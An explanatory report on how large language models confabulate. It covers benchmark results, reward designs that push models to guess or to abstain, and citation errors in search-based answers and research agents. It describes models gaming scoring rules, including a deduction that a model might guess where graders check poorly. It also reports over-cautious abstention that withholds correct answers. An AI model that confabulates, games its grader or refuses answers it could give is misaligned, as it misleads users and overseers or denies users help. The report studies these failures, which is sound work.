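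Among open models, Jackson and colleagues likewise found that larger ones were more accurate but not reliably better at declining to answer. Because Llama 3.1 405B guessed less, it had a better net score than versions of Kimi K2, a larger model.

Longer reasoning also makes models more capable, but its effect on guessing varies by model. The leaderboard lists many models at several reasoning settings, which allows comparisons within the same underlying model.

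| Model and setting | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 29% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 38% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2, highest | 44% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no reasoning | 45% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, highest | 46% | 33% |

Some reasoning gave GPT-5.2 more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Going from the medium to the highest setting then added 6 percentage points of right answers and 7 of wrong ones, so the extra reasoning mostly turned abstentions into guesses that were right about half the time. In Opus 4.6, reasoning added few right answers but removed about a fifth of the wrong ones, apparently by helping the model detect when it lacked the answer.

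Later training probably accounts for most of these differences, as in Li's tests. Restraint can therefore increase with capability, as it did between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2, or decrease, as it did between GPT-4o and o3. Even if future models know more, they may still guess about what they don't know.

### When the questions change

A benchmark loses its value once it is saturated, meaning that leading models answer most of it correctly. Testers then replace the questions or the whole test. Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, from its main index in January 2026 and GPQA Diamond, a science test, in September. In October it replaced Humanity's Last Exam, which had been designed as a final academic test, with a revised set of 1,000 questions. The same update moved AA-Omniscience to version 1.1, less than a year after its launch, and cut it from 6,000 questions to 3,000.

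Since the change removed saturated questions, scores from the two versions can't form one series. On version 1, Fable 5.1 got about 4,020 questions right and 1,440 wrong, and gave partial answers or none to the other 540. In an extreme case, if the new version had only dropped 3,000 questions that Fable 5.1 answers correctly, the model's share of right answers would have fallen from about 67% to 34%, and its share of wrong answers would have risen from about 24% to 48%, with no change in its answers to the remaining questions.

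| | All 6,000 questions | After removing 3,000 it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 67% | 34% |
| Wrong | 24% | 48% |
| Net score | 43 | −14 |
| Hallucination rate | 73% | 73% |

The wrong-answer share would double and the net score would fall by 57 points without any change in the model. The real effect was presumably much smaller, but it works in the same direction for most models. The rise from 44 to 67 between September and late 2026 came despite this effect, so the true improvement is probably larger than 23 points.

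The hallucination rate doesn't change in this example because it ignores questions that a model gets right. Strong models would have answered most of the saturated questions correctly, so the change of benchmark version should affect their hallucination rates less than the other measures. The fall from about 73% for Fable 5.1 to about 57% for Fable 5.2 is therefore fairly good evidence that the newer model guesses less, and it is too large to be explained by rounding alone.

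Switching benchmarks can also hide progress. GPT-4o got 38% right on SimpleQA in 2024, and GPT-5 got 39% right on AA-Omniscience in 2025. The scores are similar because AA-Omniscience has harder questions. GPT-4o gets only 24% right on it, so GPT-5 knew much more. Two benchmarks can still agree closely on the gap between the same two models. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 17 points on both SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience, although Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 16 points higher on SimpleQA Verified.

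Filtering for difficulty can also exaggerate progress. If testers keep the questions that today's models miss, some of those misses will have been bad luck, such as a wrong guess between two dates. A later model with the same knowledge would get some of these questions right and appear to have improved. This put GPT-4 models at a disadvantage on SimpleQA, and may have done the same to leading models of 2025 on AA-Omniscience. The effect can hardly explain a rise in accuracy from 39% to 67%, but it is a reason to distrust small gains just after a test comes out.

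Training on the public questions could also inflate scores, since anyone can download the 600 that Jackson and colleagues published. A model trained on them should do better on the public questions than on the private ones. When version 1.1 came out, Artificial Analysis compared the two sets across 86 models and found almost no difference. Public scores were 0.2 points lower on average, and the correlation between public and private scores was 0.991. Training on the public questions therefore doesn't seem to have driven the general rise, though an average could hide one or two exceptions.

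### Fields of knowledge and the cost of checking

The remaining errors might have shifted towards particular fields even as the total fell. At launch, no model led in every field. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Weaker models also had specialities, such as Grok 4 Fast, which ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

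These rankings help someone choose a model for a particular job. They don't show which fields have the most errors, because Artificial Analysis scales the scores within each field, so the best model appears green and the worst red even if every model does badly. Unscaled scores wouldn't show whether errors have moved to rarer facts either, since law and medicine both contain famous facts and obscure ones. For that, the benchmark would need to record how often each fact appears in public text, as the studies of rare facts did.

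Neither AA-Omniscience nor SimpleQA, in its original or verified version, measures how long a person would take to find out that an answer is wrong. The cost that AA-Omniscience records is the price of the computing a model uses to answer. The NumPy question and the one about the Arkansas farm count equally, although a programmer could settle the first from the release notes in a minute or two, while the second requires finding and reading a 1963 judgment.

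The question design also leaves out the claims that are hardest to check. Jackson and colleagues wanted every question to have a short, exact answer, such as a name, date or number, and discarded ambiguous ones, such as how much copper the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at full capacity at a certain price. This makes automatic grading possible but excludes most explanations, summaries and judgements about evidence. If a model's errors shifted from names and dates to claims of these kinds, its score would rise. Newer tests such as HalluHard and FACTS include longer answers or supplied documents, but a benchmark for the second hypothesis would also have to measure how long people take to check the answers.

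## Experiments in training models to admit ignorance

Most models guess when they don't know the answer to an AA-Omniscience question, despite instructions not to. Kalai and colleagues blame the way other tests score answers. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

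Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined work this way. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may still score below a confabulation. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data and training methods, so the incentive to guess also influences how models are trained. The survey shows that this incentive exists, but measuring how much guessing it causes requires experiments that change the reward.

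### The penalty rule

The obvious remedy is to deduct points for errors. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence t, a tester therefore sets

L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 0.75/0.25 = 3 points for t = 0.75, and 9 points for t = 0.9. The 2025 preprint misprints the 3 as 2. AA-Omniscience's net score uses a penalty of 1, so it still rewards any guess that is more likely right than wrong.

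Examiners have long used such penalties, for instance in earlier versions of the American SAT and in India's engineering entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. A single model could then score best under every penalty by adjusting how readily it answers, whereas with hidden penalties a bold model scores best under one and a cautious model under another.

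### Four frontier models under different rules

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tried this on the full SimpleQA test with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. (The notes to their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper Evaluating large language models for accuracy*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.) They also tested a simple remedy for confabulation. The model answers each question twice, then gives its first answer if it judges that the two agree and says "I don't know" if not.

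The table shows the results when the question mentioned no scoring rule. The wrong-answer shares are accuracy minus net score, so they may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

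The check removed between about two wrong answers (Gemini 3 Pro) and four (GPT-5) for each right answer it removed. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. If each error carried a penalty of even half a point or so, the check would be worth using for all of them.

The check misses errors that a model gives twice. A quarter of the answers GPT-5 still gave were wrong, and an overseer who tested those answers by asking again would often get the same wrong answer. The remedy therefore reduces confabulation, but a larger share of the remaining errors are hard to detect, at least for anyone who relies on consistency.

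Stating a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer helped even without the check. Net scores, as a percentage of all questions, rose from 5 to 18 for GPT-5, from 2 to 22 for Grok 4, from 7 to 14 for Opus 4.5 and from 43 to 46 for Gemini 3 Pro. The models generally abstained more as the stated penalty grew, but they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the attempted answers were wrong, although answering was worthwhile only with at least a 75% chance of being right.

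Kalai and colleagues also report that the check helps when errors carry no penalty, provided that the question includes the scoring rule. This result is weaker than it seems because they changed the check in that condition, having the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Doing so raised accuracy by only one or two points.

### What reasoning training did

Reasoning models learn largely from problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, so the scoring rule can directly shape their behavior during training. In April 2025, OpenAI's system card for two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, reported results on PersonQA, the company's test of facts about people. o3 gave false answers to 33% of the questions and o4-mini to 48%, against 16% for the earlier reasoning model o1. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, both right and wrong,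 and that o4-mini, as a smaller model, had less knowledge of the world. This leaves open why o3 made so many more claims.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested a likely cause of confabulation on four open models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. A right answer earned one point and anything else earned none. They then asked questions that nobody could answer, such as word problems with a necessary number missing. In most cases, the trained models declined to answer fewer than one in ten of these. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of one set before training and 8% afterwards.

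A second version of the training replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable variants, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The three larger models then declined 79–85% of a set of unanswerable word problems, up from 0–8% with ordinary training. They also declined 70–99% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 1–9%, although the training contained only mathematics. The smallest model hardly improved on the word problems, and learned to decline only when 30% of the training problems were unanswerable. Most accuracy losses on solvable mathematics were 5 percentage points or less, but losses reached 10 points on one test with only 40 problems.

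The transfer to factual questions is striking, but the model may not have learned to recognise gaps in its own knowledge. One of the factual questions asks where all aliens are located, and recognising that nobody can answer this is different from recognising that one doesn't know when a bridge opened. On solvable problems, the new reward still gave zero for both a wrong answer and a refusal, so the old incentive to guess remained. Shi and colleagues didn't test factual questions that have answers, so a model that declined 99% of the unanswerable ones might also have declined many that it could answer. Some training examples could have encouraged this, since a manual check of 300 found that about 13% were not properly unanswerable.

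A model can be trained to reason and still abstain from answering some questions. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini are both reasoning models, but GPT-5-mini abstains far more often on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues ran both models with and without telling them that errors carried no penalty and that they should make their best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
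| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

When told to guess, GPT-5-mini gave almost as many wrong answers as o4-mini and slightly more right ones. The two models evidently have about the same knowledge of these questions, and the newer one is better at declining to answer when it lacks the answer. Guessing raised GPT-5-mini's share of right answers by 6 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 56, so its usual caution prevents roughly ten errors for every right answer lost.

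### Rewarding abstention directly

OpenAI changed how it trained GPT-5-mini, but other things changed at the same time. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison by training the same models under two rewards that differ only in how they treat abstention. The first gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The second gives "I don't know" zero points instead, which makes it the penalty rule with t = 0.5.

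Their training method has the model write a group of answers to each question, and it reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention. The first reward gives both −1, so neither is above average and the model learns nothing from the pair. The second gives the wrong answer −1 and the abstention 0, so training makes the abstention more likely. If the group also contains several right answers, the average rises above zero and training makes the abstention less likely. The method therefore encourages abstention on questions the model keeps getting wrong and discourages it on those it often gets right, without anyone having to list what the model knows.

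Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on questions from one dataset, CRAG, and tested them on CRAG and three other datasets. The table shows average results across the four datasets when the models answered from memory.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama, abstention scored as an error | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
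| Llama, abstention scored as zero | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen, abstention scored as an error | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, abstention scored as zero | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

This is the best evidence here for the incentive argument. When the reward treated abstention as an error, the models almost stopped abstaining and confabulated more than before training. Changing only the score for abstaining cut wrong answers by two-thirds or more relative to that reward. With the changed score, Llama's hallucination rate fell from 78% before training to 30% after it.

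How many right answers the models lost depends on what they are compared with. Llama's share of right answers was only 1 point lower than before training. Compared with the versions trained for accuracy, Llama gave about a sixth fewer right answers and Qwen about a third fewer. A developer who competes on accuracy would make the second comparison.

### Does it carry over to unfamiliar questions?

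Llama's wrong answers fell by 63% on CRAG, the dataset it had trained on, and by 37%, 65% and 75% on the other three. The 37% drop was on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, where Llama still answered 31% of the questions wrongly. Qwen's wrong answers fell by more on every dataset, but on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps, its right answers, already few, also fell by more than half.

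Wei and colleagues also tested their method on school mathematics, which is further from the training material. Wrong answers fell from 16% to 13% and right ones rose slightly. R-Tuning, an older technique, trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions that it never gets right in many attempts. On the same test, a model trained this way abstained on 91% of the problems and solved 2%, although it had solved 83% before training. Abstention can therefore carry over too widely to other kinds of question, as well as too little, and the training method makes a large difference.

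All of these tests use short questions with known answers, mostly about facts. They show transfer between collections of questions, but they don't establish transfer to every subject a user might raise.

Instead of abstaining, a model can attach a confidence to each answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this with the reward

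reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence that the model states. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and one given with no confidence earns zero. For an answer with probability p of being right, the best q is p itself, and the average reward is then p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

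This second property doesn't hold for every reasonable-looking formula. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the squared one, an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, even when the model states the ideal confidence of 50%, while a certainly wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. Training would then favour giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence over making a fair attempt.

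Damani and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On new questions of the kind used in training, the error was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy stayed about the same (63% and 62%). On six unfamiliar datasets, the error was 0.40 before any reinforcement learning, 0.46 after the ordinary kind, and 0.21 with the new reward. The new reward therefore improved calibration on unfamiliar questions too, but the error was seven times as large as on familiar ones, and Damani and colleagues say it is often still high.

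The model's confidence values were wrong on unfamiliar questions, but they still ranked answers about as well as on familiar ones. A right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one about 68% of the time on unfamiliar questions and 69% on familiar ones, where 50% would be chance. A developer with some test questions from the new field could correct the values, but a user with a single answer could not.

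Stating a confidence level also doesn't remove a false statement. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. A low stated confidence protects readers only if they heed it.

### How many useful answers go missing

Stricter rules for when a model should answer prevent more errors but also suppress more right answers. Wei and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, took away 1 for a wrong one, and varied the score for "I don't know". Answering has the higher expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds (1 + s)/2, where s is the score for "I don't know". These results are for Llama on the CRAG benchmark with documents supplied.

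| Score for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Moving from the first rule to the second cut wrong answers by 7.5 percentage points and right answers by 1.1. Moving to the third cut wrong answers by only 3.6 more points and right answers by 6.1. This is roughly as expected, since the last step drops answers with a 50–75% chance of being right, and 63% of them were right. The model was still wrong on nearly 16% of the questions under the strictest rule, and more caution of this kind would mostly remove correct answers.

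Larger commercial models also withhold answers they could give. When Kalai and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 that wrong answers carried no penalty, its accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 37% to 46%. Its ordinary replies had therefore omitted about a fifth of the answers it could get right.

At a larger scale, the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell from about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro to about 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with almost no change in accuracy. Wrong answers fell by 18 percentage points as a share of all questions. Withholding Gemini 3 Pro's answers at random until wrong ones fell by that much would also have removed 25 points of right ones, so the newer version must be much better at identifying its doubtful answers. The consistency check, applied to Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA, removed about as many wrong answers but also removed 10 points of right ones, which suggests that changes made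 by the developer can work far better than a filter added afterwards.

Gemini 3.1 Pro may know things its predecessor didn't, so this comparison, unlike the controlled experiments, could hide right answers lost to greater caution. Models don't seem to need great capability to abstain, since most of the controlled studies used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Kalai and colleagues argue that abstaining can even be easier for a weak model. One that knows no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to work out which answers to trust.

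### Answers that nobody can grade

Every reward described so far requires a known right answer to grade against, which most explanations and summaries lack. Developers often have to rely on human raters or another model to grade such work, and either may accept a false claim. Kalai and colleagues note that model graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

The penalty rule can be extended to show what such mistakes would do. Suppose the grader accepts every right answer and also a share m of the wrong ones. Answering then earns on average

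p + (1 − p) × m − (1 − p) × (1 − m) × L

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0, and an error the grader catches loses 3 points. With a perfect grader, answering scores better on average than abstaining only above 75% confidence. If the grader marks half of the errors as correct, the threshold drops to 50%. If it marks three-quarters of them as correct, a guess that is certain to be wrong scores an average of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as abstaining, and any guess with some chance of being right scores more. In general, if t is the threshold with a perfect grader, guessing beats abstaining at any confidence above zero once the share of errors missed reaches t.

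Graders miss more errors in some kinds of claim than in others. When unsure, a model that could tell these kinds apart would get the most reward by abstaining on claims the grader checks well and guessing on claims it checks badly. This would be the most troubling form of the shift hypothesis, in which measured confabulation falls but the remaining errors are concentrated where checking is weakest.

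This is a deduction from the scoring rule. TruthRL, the calibration experiments and the experiments with unanswerable mathematics problems all tested models on questions with a known correct response, so they don't confirm it or rule it out. The transfer they found gives some reason for hope, because a model that learns a general habit of abstaining when unsure might keep it where no grader can check. Testing this would require claims whose truth the experimenters know but the training grader cannot check.

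## Tests with web search and supplied documents

A model that can look up a fact doesn't have to guess or admit ignorance. Many chatbots now search the web during a conversation, and companies connect models to their own files. Both are forms of retrieval, which means giving a model documents or search results to answer from. Retrieval should help most with rare facts, because a single clear page can supply a fact the model didn't learn well in training. But retrieval also adds steps, and the model can make a new kind of error at each one.

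### From the question to the citation

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when a small museum opened.

| Step | What the model does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Turns the question into search terms | The question has the museum's name wrong, and the search finds nothing useful |
| Fetch | Opens pages from the results | The answer is in a PDF that the model can't open |
| Select | Picks the passages to use | The page is outdated, mistaken or about another museum |
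| Read | Takes the facts from the passage | The model mistakes the year of construction for the year of opening |
| Write | Combines the facts into an answer | The model adds that the museum is the county's oldest, which no source supports |
| Cite | Attaches a source to each claim | The link works and is on topic, but the page doesn't back the claim |

Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, which summarises a study of legal research tools, divides the process into retrieval and generation and warns that any step may introduce errors. Even if each of the six steps worked 98% of the time, independently of the others, at least one step would fail for about 11% of answers.

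*Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes tests from February 2026, in which researchers asked six models daily questions about BBC News reports in six languages. The paper notes that a search can fail if, for example, the question contains a wrong name, the retrieved page lacks the necessary fact, or the page is in a language the model learned poorly.

The source can itself be a confabulation. In June 2023 an American judge attached to his published order an invented court decision that a lawyer had cited. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis both added the invented decision's full text, with links to other invented cases, and removed it within a few days.

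Research agents, which search many times and write a long report, also have to pass information between their parts. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines agents in which a planner divides up the work, researchers write one-page notes, and a writer turns the notes into a report. Each note has its own reference numbering, so the writer can easily attach a claim to the wrong reference. The study also warns its human annotators that a sentence in the report may draw only on a source's title.

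### Short questions with a findable answer

Search works very well on short factual questions. GPT-4o got 38% of SimpleQA's questions right from memory. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites 90% for a version of GPT-4o with search and 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with search. It puts SimpleQA's error rate at about 3%, which leaves little room for improvement above 95%. These results are good evidence that search removes most errors on hard-to-recall facts if some page states the answer outright.

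Error rates are also low for long answers on well-documented subjects. OpenAI reported rates between 0.6% and 5.7% for five of its 2025 models on three such tests with browsing. Search may explain little of this, since Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 family has error rates as low as around 1% on one of these tests, LongFact, without it.

In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used Google's FACTS suite to test 15 models. In separate tests, the models answered questions from memory, answered questions with a search tool, and wrote long answers that had to stay within a supplied document. A fourth test used images. The table shows the accuracy of seven of the models.

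| Model | Memory | Search | Supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 84% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 64% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 78% | 70% |
| o3 | 57% | 75% | 36% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 31% | 73% | 62% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 68% | 58% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 16% | 67% | 43% |

The memory and search columns use different questions, so the difference between a model's two scores doesn't measure how much search helped it. The gaps between models can still be compared, and they are much smaller with search. Scores for all 15 models spanned 61 percentage points from memory and 24 with search. GPT-5 mini was 40 points behind GPT-5 from memory but only 10 behind with search, so search evidently makes up for much of what a small model doesn't know.

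Staying within a supplied document seems to be a separate skill from recalling facts or searching the web. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13 points on memory and 20 on search, but scored 5 points lower on supplied documents, a drop larger than the margins of error. o3 was among the best models on memory but second worst on documents. These scores measure only accuracy, so they don't separate false answers from abstentions on the memory and search tests.

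By March 2026 the best scores had risen by two or three points on each test. Mikhail Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI evaluations, listed GPT-5.2 as the leader on documents (76%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the leader on search (86%) and memory (79%).

### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to be difficult even for models that can search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the questions on research papers draw on papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half on papers with more than 1,000. Another model plays the user and asks follow-up questions until the tested model has replied three times. Each question includes an instruction to cite a source for factual claims.

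For law, research and medicine, an automated judge splits the replies into single claims and follows each citation, reading the full source where it can. A claim fails if the cited work doesn't exist as described or doesn't support the claim. For programming, the whole reply fails if the judge finds even one installation command, import or function call that refers to something that doesn't exist.

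The table shows the failure rates of the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search. GPT-5.2 reasoned before answering in both conditions.

| Field | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 34% | 36% | 45% | 33% |
| Research papers | 75% | 53% | 84% | 30% |
| Medical guidelines | 74% | 49% | 86% | 29% |
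| Programming | 32% | 16% | 26% | 29% |
| Average | 54% | 38% | 60% | 30% |

Search helped most with research papers and medical guidelines, where answers depend on details in particular documents. In two of the eight comparisons, the rate rose slightly with search. GPT-5.2 did no better on law with search. Without search, its rate on law was 29% at the lowest reasoning setting, 34% at medium and 26% at the highest, so longer reasoning doesn't reliably lower the rate.

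These rates are far above the few per cent on older tests, partly because HalluHard's questions are harder and partly because its standard is stricter. A true statement with the wrong citation fails HalluHard, although it isn't a confabulation, so the rates overstate how many claims are false. More capable models generally had lower rates. Without search or extended reasoning, the rates were 85% for GPT-5 nano, 72% for GPT-5 and 59% for GPT-5.2. Both models in the table date from late 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

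Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies.

### Invented sources and misread ones

If search merely led models to misread real sources instead of inventing them, more claims would cite a real source that doesn't support them. The research-paper questions can test this because Fan and colleagues report separately on whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. The existence check also covers the details of the reference, so some real works fail it because the model described them wrongly. Subtracting existence failures from total failures leaves the claims that cite a real, correctly described source that doesn't support them.

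| Model | All failures | Source missing or misdescribed | Real source, claim unsupported | Real sources' share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 28% | 47% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 53% | 6% | 46% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 39% | 45% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30% | 7% | 23% | 76% |

Search cut missing and misdescribed sources by about four-fifths in both models. Claims citing a real source that didn't support them fell by half in Opus 4.5 but stayed almost as common in GPT-5.2, so nearly all of GPT-5.2's improvement came from the drop in missing and misdescribed sources. Claims with unsupportive sources made up a larger share of failures in both models because the other errors fell more.

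The totals can't show what happened to individual claims. GPT-5.2 may have replaced some invented sources with misread ones while correcting a similar number of other claims.

In one such error, a model claimed that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, with correct details. But the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A reader who knew the paper only by its title would have no reason to doubt the claim.

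Fan and colleagues suggest that models recall titles and function names better than contents because the names appear all over the web, while the details appear only in the full text. Search doesn't automatically close this gap, because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Opus 4.5 also cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often. This probably explains part of Opus 4.5's advantage, perhaps because its sources were easier to read.

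### Citations in research reports

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models as research agents, checking whether the links in their reports worked, led to a relevant page and supported the claim. Most links worked and led to relevant pages, but every provider scored lowest on factual support.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of cited web addresses were fabricated. It also quotes another benchmark, in which the cited pages supported the claims in 78% of citations by OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those by Claude with search. The 6–22% of citations that were unsupported is somewhat higher than the share of fabricated addresses, though the two ranges come from different tests.

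The two problems can also compound. Suppose 10% of an agent's links lead nowhere, and a tester checks only the working ones and finds that 90% of them support their claims. Then 81% of all the links support their claims.

A small agent's unsupported claims seem to come partly from reading too little of each source. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) varied how much of each source the agent could read. Reading more raised the share of cited claims that their sources supported from 45% to 58%. When the agent was given the correct sources instead of the ones it had found, reading more raised the share from 37% to 58%, so having the right documents didn't make its citations more faithful. Reading more didn't help the agent find evidence, though. It cited only about 40% of the sources it should have, because its search had missed the rest.

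This suggests that developers can reduce misreadings fairly easily by giving agents longer passages to read, though larger models may have other weaknesses. Even with the correct sources and more text, the small agent's citations did not support 42% of its cited claims.

### Legal tools

Makers of legal research software adopted retrieval early. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested leading commercial tools and found that they still hallucinated 17–33% of the time, as quoted by UNC Law Library. The library adds that courts find fake cases and quotations easier to recognise than misstatements of what a real case held. A tool that retrieves real cases should produce fewer fake cases and quotations, but it can still misstate a holding.

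HalluHard took 200 of its 250 legal questions from the same study, but the two sets of figures can't show whether legal answers have improved. HalluHard's rates with search, 33% and 36%, count failed claims, while the older rates, which look no worse, count failed answers. If each claim had a 33% chance of failing, independently of the others, an answer with five claims would contain at least one failure 86% of the time. The models in HalluHard also had to handle follow-up questions, and they used ordinary web search instead of a legal database.

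The most recent results come from tests with supplied documents. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, built a benchmark in which an agent receives a client's files, such as contracts, templates and emails, and must produce a finished piece of legal work. In one public example, the agent reviews a set of contracts before an acquisition and reports how the change of ownership would affect each one.

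Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* has 120 private tasks of this kind from 24 areas of law. Three models grade each piece of work against a list of criteria, and the task's score is the share of graders that mark every criterion as met. A separate check compares the work with the client's files. If it finds a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, the task scores zero whatever the grades.

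The table shows six of the entries from early December 2026.

| Model | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.7 | 9.4% | 92.8% | 0.74 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

A model could score low even if it rarely hallucinated. Astra for Law 6.2 made about four material hallucinations in all 120 tasks (0.03 per task), so it lost nearly all its points for missing criteria. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met the most criteria of the top fifteen models, so it would have looked the best to someone who checked only for missing points. But it made more than 50 times as many material hallucinations as Astra for Law.

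Claude Fable 5.2 made at least ten times as many material hallucinations here as GPT-6.2 Astra, even though it has the best net score on AA-Omniscience, where models answer from memory. As in FACTS, a model that knows a lot doesn't necessarily keep to the documents.

The best rates look much lower than the 17–33% for the older research tools. The comparison is loose, because agents on Harvey's tasks receive the relevant files, while a research tool has to find the law first. Artificial Analysis also leaves minor errors out of the score and uses models to check the work, which may miss hallucinations that a lawyer would catch. But a rate of a few per hundred long documents shows that current models can stay close to the sources they are given.

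### Facts that search can't settle

When a fact hasn't been published, search can't find it and a model should say so. Models seem better at admitting that information is missing when they have a document than when they answer from memory. In August 2026, Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* tested whether models would invent evidence for a figure that a long document didn't contain. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, scored 100%, GPT-5.5 scored 98%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81%. By contrast, GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience, where models answer from memory. A model can check a whole document to establish that a figure is missing, but it is harder to be sure that a fact is missing from the web.

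A model with web search could be more likely to give a wrong answer about a subject with a few thin pages than about one with none. Fan and colleagues gave models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some invented and others real but little known. The models tended to decline questions about the invented works and to answer incorrectly about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real work leaves enough traces in the training text to encourage a guess. Scattered search results might have the same effect.

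No test of citation support detects errors in the source itself. If one local history dates the museum's opening to 1926 and another to 1928, a model that picks the wrong year and cites its source correctly will pass. A model will also pass if it repeats a mistake from the only page on a subject, and an overseer who follows the link will find that the page supports the model's claim.

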